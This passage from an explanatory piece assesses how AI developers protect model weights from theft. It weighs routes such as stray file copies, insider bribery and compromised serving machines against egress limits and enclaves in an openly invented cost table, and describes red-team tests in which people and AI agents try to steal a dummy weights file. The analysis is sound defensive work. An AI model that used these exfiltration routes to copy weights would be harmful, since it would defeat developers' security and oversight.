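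1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%.

Managers might also approve a more dangerous model, or put off the secured building, because they think the weights are already safe.

Isolating the weights can also draw attention away from protecting research ideas, which can be stolen even if the weights are in a vault. According to RAND, the computing a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival that stole two years of a developer's unpublished progress would need only an eighth as much computing to match a given model.

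Attackers have different budgets, so a partial measure can put a theft beyond the reach of many of them without stopping the strongest. How much it helps depends on the cost of the cheapest route that remains. The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, for a developer that adopts the first three steps in order.

| Route to the weights | At the start | Stray copies removed | Egress limit added | Enclave added |
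|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a forgotten file | 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Bribe an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Take over serving machines | 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
| Enter the building | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Cheapest route** | **0.1** | **1** | **4** | **12** |

On RAND's scale, a criminal syndicate has up to $1 million, which is too little to steal the weights if the egress limit is in place. With the enclave, the theft is also too expensive for an ordinary state operation with $10 million. A top-priority operation with $1 billion can still afford every route, and only the full-isolation measures would make entering the building more expensive.

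The costs rise unevenly, and some spending achieves nothing by itself. If the developer had added the cap and the enclave but left the forgotten file on a connected server outside both, the theft would still cost $100,000. The critics are right about that developer, but not about one that has closed the cheap routes and knows which attackers can still pay for the others.

A developer can find out which of the two it is by having people and AI agents try to steal a dummy file as large as its flagship model. OpenAI now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in the evidence it uses to decide whether training can proceed. Such tests are most informative if the attackers may use any route, including bribing a colleague or finding an old backup, because testing only the boundary can't reveal copies kept outside it.
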